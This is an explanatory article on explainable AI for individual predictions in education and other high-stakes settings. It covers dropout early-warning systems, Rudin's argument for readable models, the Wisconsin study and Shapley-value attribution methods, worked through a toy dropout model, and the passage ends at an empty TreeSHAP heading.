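# Using explainable AI to question individual predictions in education and other high-stakes settings

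## Black-box predictions about people and how they can be explained afterwards

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods that help people understand why a computer model produced a particular output. Much of it concerns models that make predictions about individual people, such as whether a pupil will leave school early, an applicant will repay a loan, a patient has a disease, or a defendant will be arrested again. Schools, lenders, hospitals and courts use these predictions when they decide whom to help, refuse, treat or detain. Often neither the person affected nor the official in charge can see how the model used the facts on file to reach its prediction. Researchers have developed tools that try to explain predictions afterwards, and the best known are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

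### From features to a score, and from a score to a decision

The inputs to such a model are called features, such as a student's attendance or number of missing assignments. The output is usually a score. To build the model, developers gather past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible.

*Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) describes a fairly typical system run by Montana's education agency. Its features are attendance, in-school suspensions, grades, credits and the number of times a student changed school in the past year. The system combines them using logistic regression, a standard formula that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of dropping out.

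Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a predicted probability into a decision, and the choices differ. Montana's system marks a student as "at risk" above 0.15 and as "extremely at risk" from 0.35. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), which compares 14 models on records of online study, treats 0.3 as a sensible cut-off in the fourth week of a course. Montana's rule would flag a student with a risk of 0.2, but the 0.3 cut-off would not. Wisconsin's system, in use from 2012 to 2023, used more than 40 features to estimate a student's probability of graduating on time, and added a category of low, moderate or high risk. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no firm guidance on what to do with the probability or the category.

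Wherever the threshold lies, some flags will be wrong. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe a hypothetical warning system for a physics exam, tested on 1,000 students. It sorts 93% of them correctly, but only 30 of the 80 students it flags go on to fail, and it misses 20 of the 50 who do fail. Real systems make similar mistakes. Drawing on earlier studies, Clausen and colleagues put the share of flagged students who graduate without any extra help at between a fifth and a third. A teacher therefore cannot tell from the score whether the flag on a particular student is wrong.

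Besides issuing dropout warnings, models grade exams, scan recordings of online tests for signs of cheating, and rank applicants for admission. Outside education, lenders use them to score borrowers, doctors use them to help with diagnosis, and American judges see risk scores when they decide on bail and parole. Kieser and colleagues separate high-stakes educational uses, such as admissions, from low-stakes ones, such as a practice platform that picks the next exercise. In *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for particular care in schools: those assessed are typically minors, and the outputs can affect the course of their education.

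### An invented student

The toy model below shows each step from features to decision. The model and the student are invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A college scores dropout risk from three yes/no features: no login for a week (L), two or more missing assignments (M) and part-time enrolment (P). Each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

Risk in percent = 10 + 10L + 20M + 5P + 25LM + 10MP

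Every student starts at 10. The products LM and MP equal 1 only when both features are present, so a week without a login adds 10 points by itself and another 25 if assignments are also missing. The college flags every student who scores 50 or above. Three yes/no features give only eight possible cases.

| Features present | No login for a week (L) | Two or more assignments missing (M) | Part-time (P) | Risk (%) | Flagged |
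|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | 10 | no |
| L | yes | no | no | 20 | no |
| M | no | yes | no | 30 | no |
| P | no | no | yes | 15 | no |
| LM | yes | yes | no | 65 | yes |
| LP | yes | no | yes | 25 | no |
| MP | no | yes | yes | 45 | no |
| LMP | yes | yes | yes | 80 | yes |

The example student has all three features and scores 80.

### Two ways for a model to be a black box

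Anyone who has the formula can follow how the example student's score is calculated. Models that allow this are readable, or "interpretable" in the research literature. A black box is a model that people cannot follow from inputs to prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary, with an owner who keeps its workings secret. A deep neural network, for example, passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic and can contain millions of adjustable numbers, so seeing them all would not help a person follow a prediction. Rudin's main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, and whose computation requires more than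 130 factors.

Disclosing a model's formula would end the secrecy but do little to make a complex model easier to understand. The toy model is about as simple as a model can reasonably be, but it would still be a black box to the college if a vendor sold the scores and withheld the formula.

A readable model also doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask the right question about it. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education used a simple rule to score students for the risk that they were receiving a grant improperly. The rule had three features: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, report that it assigned higher risk to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents, and that students with a non-European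 migration background were treated unequally as a result. This went unnoticed for more than ten years, during which the agency scored over 350,000 students. Because migration background was not one of the features, a reader of the rule would also have needed to know which students tend to live near their parents to see the problem.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two ways a complex model can be opaque. "Training opacity" means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's internal numbers, and "inference opacity" means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Explanations of individual predictions address only inference opacity.

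### Explaining one prediction after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction produced after training, usually with a separate method. A readable model doesn't need one, because the formula that produces the score also explains it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by whether the readable part is used to compute the prediction. Changing a weight in the toy formula changes the scores, but deleting a post-hoc explanation leaves them all the same.

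An explanation can also be global, describing a model's overall behaviour, or local, describing one prediction. In the toy model, missing assignments add 20 points for a student with neither of the other features. They add 55 for the example student, who would otherwise score 25. The average effect over the four possible combinations of the other two features is 37.5 points, which is a fair global summary but does not match the effect for any individual student.

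In *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Saqr and López-Pernas argue for local explanations in teaching by drawing a similar contrast between one student and the whole class. Their model predicts a final grade of 64.9 for one student, against an average prediction of 68.5, and the largest deductions come from infrequent and irregular contributions to the course forum. Each deduction is an attribution, a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. A teacher could talk to this student about forum participation, while a ranking of what matters for the class as a whole might highlight a different feature. Saqr and López-Pernas found very few education studies that had used local explanations.

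### Probing a model is different from reading its internals

Descriptions of XAI often say that it shows how a model works internally. The European Digital Education Hub's *Insights from the community workshop on explainable AI in education* contrasts the ordinary black box with XAI, which "reveals its decision-making steps". *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) also says that post-hoc methods recover some account of a model's internal reasoning, then describes SHAP and LIME as methods that change the input and observe how the output changes.

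SHAP divides a prediction among the features, LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case, and a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different prediction. All three can work without access to the model's internals, by sending it inputs and observing its predictions. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* summarises the methods that work on any kind of model in four steps: sample the data, alter it, collect the model's predictions, and aggregate them. Hatherley and colleagues describe post-hoc explanation as reverse engineering from a system's record of inputs and outputs, which is close, though many tools also create new inputs and submit those.

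Suppose the vendor of the toy model withholds the formula but lets an analyst submit any combination of features. After eight queries the analyst has the complete table and can predict every score, but still does not know how the model works. The vendor's program could produce the same table by computing the formula, looking up the answer in a list of eight entries, or working through a tree of yes/no questions. Eight queries are enough only because the model is tiny. Forty yes/no features have more than a trillion combinations, so a method that probes a model of that size has to sample a few and rely on assumptions about the rest.

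The difference between behaviour and mechanism matters in a dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to it even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear stand-in could use race even if COMPAS does not. A stand-in that matches a model's scores well but uses different features has poor faithfulness, the term for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin's objection leaves open whether COMPAS uses race. Even if it does not, its scores could still be unfair, since the Dutch grant rule produced unequal treatment without any feature for migration background.

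Some explanation methods, however, need access to the model's internals. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, explains that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision-tree models, uses the structure of the trees in its calculation. Gradient methods for neural networks work backwards through the layers to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Both still measure only how much each input mattered. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews separate research that tries to reconstruct the algorithm inside a network, and distinguishes this from the measures of input importance that SHAP and LIME produce.

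How much it matters that an explanation leaves out a model's internal workings depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, regard it as an advantage that a method can leave them out. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model, and the lender does not have to publish its algorithm. An engineer who suspects that a diagnostic model relies on an accidental feature of its training images has more reason to want to know how the model works.

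### Who asks for explanations, and what they hope to get

Wachter and colleagues start from the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, find grounds for contesting it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. The example student could want any of these. A teacher who sees the flag has to decide whether to act on it and what help to offer, and a doctor or a judge faces much the same problem with higher stakes. Developers look for faults in the system, and administrators and auditors have to answer for it as a whole. Bortolaso (2025), in *Explainable AI in Education*, also wants explanations to help students plan and reflect on their own learning, which may be difficult with only a list of attributions.

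Most of these people hope for some mixture of accountability, justified trust and validation. Accountability means that an institution has to give reasons for a decision and answer questions about them. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes this from transparency, which only means providing information, and treats the ability to explain the reasons for a decision as key to challenging it. Post-hoc tools are somewhat poorly suited to accountability because they describe a pattern in the model's behaviour, while a student who disputes a flag wants a reason that the college is prepared to defend.

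Trust is the benefit that writers on XAI most often hope for, and Saqr and López-Pernas call transparency a prerequisite for it. That trust needs to be justified, because an explanation that made teachers more confident in every flag, right or wrong, would do harm. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, accept that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. They argue that doctors can still use the explanation as evidence, especially alongside information about the system's reliability and training data.

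Validation means checking that the model works and that it works for acceptable reasons. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* gives the example of a model that unexpectedly depends on one feature. Local explanations can also help with known mistakes. In earlier work, Saqr and López-Pernas used them to investigate students whom a model had wrongly predicted to be low or high achievers. In the toy model, part-time enrolment accounts for 15 of the example student's 80 points. A college that learned this could check its records to see whether part-time students with missing assignments leave more often than full-time students with missing assignments.

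## Before explaining: whether a black box is needed, what is being asked and what access is required

A college that wants to explain its dropout flags should first check whether it needs a black box. If a readable model predicts about as well, the college can use that instead and doesn't need a separate explanation, which could be wrong. Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

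### Rudin's case for readable models

Much of the argument depends on a claim about accuracy. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning such as age or attendance, Rudin writes that neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, provided that someone has prepared the features well. The main example is a competitor to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for a short list of if-then rules that fits the data, produced the following model from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

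- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

A readable model can also help improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but seeing what a model was doing helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

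Rudin also thinks that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. This is a strong objection to stand-in models such as the one ProPublica fitted to COMPAS, but a weaker one to counterfactuals. If a lender says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for approval, anyone with access to the model can submit that income and check. The statement can be exactly true of the model, even though it leaves out most of what the model does.

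Two further objections are practical. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to account for that separately, but may not know it is missing without a readable formula. In the toy model, a teacher who knows that the example student spent the week in hospital can see that the missing login accounts for 35 of the 80 points, and discount them. The other objection concerns typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

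### Replies to Rudin

The most obvious objection is that some data are too complex for a readable model. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition and that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but reports never having found such a task in work on criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance. A model that marks essays or analyses recordings of exams doesn't start from a table of meaningful features, so a list of three rules is unlikely to replace it.

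Dropout prediction is a harder case to judge. In *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, the best of the models that predict in the fourth week is a Random Survival Forest, which averages too many decision trees for a person to follow. It ranked students best in 90% of resampled versions of the data, so its lead is fairly secure. But its concordance score is only 0.674, which means it correctly picks which of two students will leave sooner about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. A college would still need to know how many more students the forest classifies correctly than a readable model does, which a ranking does not show.

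Another objection to readable models is that they take more work to build. Rudin agrees that finding a short and accurate list of rules can be a hard computational problem, and that many organisations lack analysts who can do it. But she considers the effort small compared with the consequences of a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if its model were just three rules that customers could copy for free. Rudin sees policy as the only solution and makes two proposals. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A college with a table of grades and attendance could follow the weaker proposal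 in an afternoon by fitting a logistic regression to the same data and counting how many more mistakes it makes than the black box.

Vendors also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a model people can game probably measures the wrong thing. The toy model has this fault, because the example student could cut the score from 80 to 45 by logging in once, without doing any work.

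Finally, many black boxes are already in use. If one flagged a student last week, the student needs an explanation of that flag, and an interpretable replacement might score the student differently and for different reasons. Post-hoc tools are therefore useful for past decisions even if Rudin is right about future ones.

### Readable designs for education

Some educational models are designed to produce readable output. Yu and colleagues describe cognitive diagnosis, which uses a learner's answers to estimate how well they have mastered each of a set of skills. A teacher can read the resulting profile, but the calculation behind it may be as opaque as any other model's.

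In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) found that explanation methods disagreed about the same students, and so turned to neural networks whose calculations people can partly follow. One of them, InterpretCC, uses a first network to select a few features for each student and a second network to make the prediction from those features alone. A teacher can therefore see every feature the second network used. However, the first network uses all the features and is hard to interpret, so a feature that wasn't selected could still have influenced the selection.

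Swamy's MultiModN processes one kind of data at a time, such as a student's work on problems and then their use of videos, and can make a prediction after each. The change in the prediction shows what each kind of data added to what came before. If a kind of data is missing, the model skips that step. In a test on 5,611 students in a ten-week online course, it predicted outcomes about as well as a conventional network that combines all the data at once. It has 12,159 adjustable numbers, compared with 427,421 in an equivalent transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Even 12,159 is far too many for a person to read, so a teacher might learn that the video data raised a student's predicted risk but not which viewing habit was responsible.

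CAPIRE, a framework for predicting dropout from engineering degrees in Argentina, focuses on making its features readable. Paz (2025), in *The CAPIRE Curriculum Graph*, draws a civil engineering curriculum as a network, with an arrow from each course to the courses that require it, and derives nine features from a student's position in it. "Blocked credits", for example, counts the credits in courses a student cannot yet take because of a missing prerequisite. "Backbone completion rate" is the share of credits the student has earned in courses on the shortest routes from entry to graduation. An adviser can act on the information that one failed course is blocking a large part of the degree.

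Adding the nine features raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.5% on a test set of about 165 students, or one more correct prediction. Blocked credits had almost no importance. Paz also describes the model as interpretable. A reader can understand each feature, but the model is a random forest of 500 trees, so the reader can't follow how it combines them.

A feature with a clear name may still not belong in the model. *CAPIRE* (2025), a companion study of teacher strikes and inflation, ranks an indicator of whether the student has dropped out as its most important feature, and its top 20 also include two versions of the student's identification number. One table gives an accuracy of 100%, while the text reports much lower performance. These are signs of leakage, which happens when a model learns from information that would not be available when making a real prediction, though the readable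 names made the problem easy to spot.

*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) sets out the basic CAPIRE framework, which makes predictions 1.5 years after enrolment, well before the typical dropout at about 2.8 years. The framework also sorts students into risk profiles, so that someone stuck on a difficult course can get academic support and someone with problems outside their studies can get counselling. Such a profile may be more useful than an explanation of a single score when a college is deciding what help to offer.

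### Whether individual scores are needed: the Wisconsin study

An institution might not need a score for each person. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined this question in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using Wisconsin's data on about 215,000 eighth graders. The state's early warning system combined large collections of decision trees, so its models were black boxes in Rudin's sense.

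The system sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But it underestimated most students' chances of graduating, and the error was larger for White students. Among students whose true graduation rate was 80%, White students scored around 35 out of 100 and non-White students scored closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put White students ahead of non-White students with the same risk. Explaining one student's score would not have revealed this difference, because finding it requires comparing the scores of whole groups with their outcomes.

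Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped students. They compared students just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, who should be nearly identical apart from the label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate covers only students near the cut-off, and it compares one label with another, so it does not show what would have happened without the system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the labels.

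Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state could have found the right students without individual data. They trained one model on all the features and another on only school and district facts, such as school size and local income, and tested both on about 40,000 students. Among the 11% of students with the lowest scores on each model's list, the graduation rate was 61% for the full model and 68% for the school-and-district model. They conclude that both lists would serve equally well. If extra help adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, and every student helped has room to improve that much, then helping 4,400 students from either list produces about 220 more graduates.

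This conclusion assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. The full model's list contains about 1,700 students who would not graduate, and the school-and-district model's list about 1,400. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, helping the students on the full model's list would produce about 215 extra graduates, compared with about 175 for the other list. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect varied between groups of students, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. They also acknowledge that targeting by school misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test students were not on the school-and-district model's high-risk list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

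Wisconsin may be an unusual case too. Its districts are highly segregated by income, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. The authors warn against applying the result to a place like New York City. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on schools or districts give equally reliable predictions, which slightly overstates the paper's results. He also said that these data offer a more actionable way to improve graduation. This is the stronger point, because a state can give a school smaller classes or better facilities without predicting which pupils will drop out.

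Later research has examined when the Wisconsin result should hold elsewhere. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals beats targeting whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) found that individual targeting did considerably better for outreach to tenants facing eviction in St. Louis, even though the city is highly segregated. They attribute this partly to high-risk homes being more spread out than the segregation would suggest. They also count the cost of travelling between neighbourhoods, which Shirali's model leaves out. They accept that Shirali's assumptions suit the allocation of resources to schools, so their findings do not overturn the Wisconsin study.

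The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction stopped providing the scores in October 2023 while it looked for tools that better met schools' needs. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses the Wisconsin system to argue that a risk model is valuable only to the extent that it improves on existing ways of finding people who need help. If it doesn't improve on them, explaining its scores is probably wasted effort.

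### Turning the question into a method

If the institution keeps a black box, the next step is to find out what the person asking wants to know. The example student could mean several things by "Why was I flagged?"

| Question | Method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Why did I score 80? | Attributions | Whether 80 is right |
| What would have changed the result? | Counterfactual explanation | Whether making that change would help me stay |
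| Is the prediction right? | Checking my records, the model's error rate for similar students, and what my teachers know | What will happen to me in particular |
| What does the model rely on in general? | Global explanation | Why it gave me this score |
| Would tutoring help? | A trial, or a comparison like the one in Wisconsin | Whether I would benefit as much as the average student |

People are most likely to get the third question wrong, because attributions can look like evidence that a prediction is correct. In the physics-exam example from Kieser and colleagues, 50 of the 80 flagged students would have passed, yet a tool could produce tidy attributions for each of those 50.

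Checking the records takes little effort and should come early. If the college had wrongly recorded the example student's assignments as missing, the correct score would be 25 and there would be no flag to explain. If it had wrongly recorded the student as part-time, the score would fall only to 65 and the student would still be flagged.

### Choosing a reference, and explaining the score or the decision

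"Why 80?" is short for "Why 80 rather than something else?", so an attribution needs a reference to compare the student with. All three features help to account for the difference if the reference is a student who has none of them, but only part-time enrolment does if it is a full-time classmate who is otherwise the same. The choice of reference should depend on the question. A student who wants to know why a friend wasn't flagged needs a comparison with that friend, while a teacher deciding whom to see first may prefer a comparison with the class average. Whoever gives the explanation should name the reference, since the numbers mean little without it.

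The score and the decision can also need different explanations. Part-time enrolment adds 15 points to the example student's score but does not change the decision to flag them, because a full-time student with the same record would score 65, still above the threshold of 50. Changing either of the other two features would remove the flag.

In Wisconsin, a student's risk category depended on more than the score. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's help page for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student was high risk only if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. Perdomo and colleagues report that this margin was about 3 points for most students. With that margin, a student scoring 75 would be high risk and a student scoring 76 would be moderate. If the margin grew to 4, the student with 75 would become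 moderate with the same score. A new exam widened the margins for the preliminary 2016–17 scores, which moved more students into the moderate group. Schools could also set their own thresholds, so they might have treated two students with identical scores differently.

### Establishing access

The available methods depend on what the institution, or whoever is questioning it, can get hold of.

- **Only the output.** A person who sees just the score can check the facts behind it and ask for reasons, but cannot find out what the model would have predicted for different facts. With the scores of many people, an analyst can look for patterns, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.
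- **Queries.** These are enough for counterfactuals, LIME and the general forms of SHAP, although most of these methods also need some data on other people, to supply a reference or to keep the submitted cases realistic.
- **The model itself.** With the weights or the tree structure, an analyst can use faster or more exact methods, such as TreeSHAP and gradients, and can keep a copy that the vendor cannot change.
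- **The training data.** These show how many similar people the model learned from, and whether there is leakage. If the toy model's developers had seen only a dozen part-time students with both other features, a score of 80 would deserve less confidence. Because the data describe other students, the college may have to limit who sees them.

Access to Wisconsin's system varied widely. The department gave Perdomo and colleagues both data and models, but a journalist had to make a public records request. *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*, the correspondence published by MuckRock, shows the department preparing redactions before it sent documents about the system.

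Schools saw the score, its margin of error and the risk category, along with separate risk ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, the attendance rating came from a fixed rule that counted more than 20 days of absence as high risk. A counsellor could easily have mistaken these ratings for an explanation, but the attendance rating did not show how much attendance had contributed to the student's score. To find that out, someone would have needed to query the model or examine it directly.

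### Keeping a record

An explanation is hard to check if nobody can reproduce the prediction. Wisconsin trained new models every year for every grade, so running a student's old data through the current model could give a different score. The department also replaced each year's preliminary scores with final ones and kept only the latter, so a family who had questioned a preliminary score might later have found no record of it. The inputs could also be unexpected. After the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, the department calculated the 2020–21 scores using test results from 2018–19.

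The college should therefore save a record at the time of the prediction. For the example student, it would contain:

- the date, the model version and the code that turns raw data into features
- the three feature values, and the logins, assignments and enrolment status behind them
- the score of 80, the threshold of 50 and the resulting flag
- the explanation method, its version and settings, and the reference
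- any random seeds

The raw data are worth saving because they change. If a student hands in an assignment late, the learning platform may no longer show that it was missing on the day the student was flagged. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, and reusing it with the same software and data normally repeats the sequence. *CAPIRE* reports its seed, 42, and the number and maximum depth of its trees, which would help another researcher rebuild the forest from the same data. The explanation may need its own seed. LIME, for example, generates random variations on a case, so two runs on the same student can produce different attributions even when the model and the score are unchanged.

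## Dividing one prediction among its inputs: Shapley values and LIME

The example student scores 80 and a student with none of the three features scores 10, which leaves 70 points to explain. These points are hard to divide because the amount one feature adds can depend on the others. In the toy model, a week without a login adds 10 points for a student with no missing assignments and 35 for a student with missing assignments, so it isn't obvious how to split the extra 25 between the two features. SHAP divides the credit using a rule from game theory, and LIME does so by fitting a simpler model.

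### The Shapley formula

One way to divide the 70 points is to start from the student with none of the features, switch on the example student's features one at a time, and note how much each adds to the score. Each feature's share depends on the order, and three features have six possible orders.

| Order of switching on | Points for L | Points for M | Points for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, P | 10 | 45 | 15 |
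| L, P, M | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| M, L, P | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| M, P, L | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| P, L, M | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| P, M, L | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 37.5 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 70. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. Some tools use only one order. Saqr and López-Pernas used one such tool, Break Down, to explain their student's predicted grade, and they warn that a different order can give a different breakdown. In the toy model, the missing login would get either 10 or 35 points, depending on the order.

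For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function, v(S), is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds to S, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the missing login, the four subsets are the empty set, M alone, P alone, and M with P:

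10 × 1/3 + 35 × 1/6 + 10 × 1/6 + 35 × 1/3 = 22.5

There is a shortcut for this model. Each feature gets the points it adds by itself, plus an equal share of the points from any product it is in. The login gets its own 10 points and half of the 25 for LM.

### Why use this rule?

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

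- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the explained score and the reference score.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and derived the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if developers change the model so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They conclude that additive methods that don't produce Shapley values, including LIME with its usual settings, must break consistency or produce attributions that don't add up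 to the score.

Someone who wants different properties could use Banzhaf values, which *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes as an alternative. Banzhaf values give every subset equal weight and lack efficiency, so they may not add up to the total. For the toy model they are the same as the Shapley values, because no interaction involves more than two features. If the developers added 12 points for students with all three features, Shapley's rule would give each feature 4 of those points, while Banzhaf's would give each feature 3 and leave 3 unassigned. A teacher would probably prefer an account that adds up. Still, the 25 points for LM arise only from the combination, and splitting them equally is a convention that further study of the model could not confirm.

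The uniqueness result also doesn't determine how to choose v. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose what replaces it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods, and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### The reference changes the attributions

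So far, absent features have taken their values from a student with none of the features. Suppose a teacher instead compares the example student with a part-time student who has logged in and has no missing assignments.

| Reference student | Reference score | L | M | P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 10 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 10 | 70 |
| Part-time only | 15 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 0 | 65 |

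The contribution of part-time enrolment falls from 10 points to 0. Five of those points disappear because the reference student now has them too. The other five were its share of the interaction with missing assignments, and are now attributed to missing assignments.

Both rows are correct, but they could lead a college to different conclusions. The zero means that both students are enrolled part-time, not that the model ignores part-time enrolment. A college that compared part-time students only with each other would never discover that the model raises their scores, and its explanations wouldn't show it if the model treated them unfairly.

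Software usually compares a person with a sample of past cases, called background data, and averages the results. The choice of sample also affects the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tested this on a diabetes dataset by keeping the models fixed and drawing different random backgrounds of 100 cases. Two runs agreed on a patient's top three features in only 77% of comparisons.

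### Getting round the cost

The formula needs a value for every subset, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The toy model has 8 subsets, a model with 11 features has 2,048, and one with 40 has more than a trillion. With a background of 100 students, each value takes 100 predictions.

Lundberg and Lee's general method, KernelSHAP, evaluates only a sample of the subsets. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which features are present. A subset of size s gets this weight:

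(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

Here C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 11 features, a subset of one or ten features gets 126 times the weight of a subset of five. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up. If the regression included every subset, its slopes would be exactly the Shapley values. With only a sample of subsets, the slopes are estimates that converge on the exact values as the sample grows, as *Shapley Values* (2025) explains.

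The estimates become much better if, whenever the software samples a subset, it also evaluates the opposite subset, which contains all the features the first one left out. The table of orders shows why. The first row (L, M, P) and the last (P, M, L) are reverses of each other, and their average is already 22.5, 37.5 and 10. Those two orders take six evaluations instead of eight. The reduction is small here, but with 40 features, one order and its reverse take only 80 evaluations.

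PermutationSHAP works this way, going through an order of the features forwards and then backwards. Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, used it alongside KernelSHAP to explain predictions of student success in five online courses. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that KernelSHAP with paired subsets gives exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. Most large models probably have interactions among three or more features, so the software needs more samples.

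Fumagalli and colleagues also explain why pairing works in general. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for opposite subsets, so anything that is the same for both doesn't affect them. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the interactions that matter, then runs a regression on only the part that affects Shapley values. They compared 11 estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, allowing roughly 100 evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, though another method was more accurate on four tasks. On a health survey with 79 features, its average squared error was less than a tenth of that of LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP.

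Another approach chooses each subset based on the earlier results. The first version could take hours or days because it refitted a statistical model after every evaluation. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. For the same total computing time, its method is on average more accurate than non-adaptive estimators if each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. A model that predicts dropout from a short table of grades usually takes less time than that to run, so a college with its own copy would gain little, but an analyst who has to query a vendor's slow server might gain more.

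*Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that a single run of KernelSHAP gives no indication of how far off its estimates are. The paper's method calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds for small neural networks, but takes much longer than one run of an estimator. These improvements give more accurate results for whichever comparison the analyst has set up, but they don't help with choosing a reference.

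### TreeSHAP and its two versions

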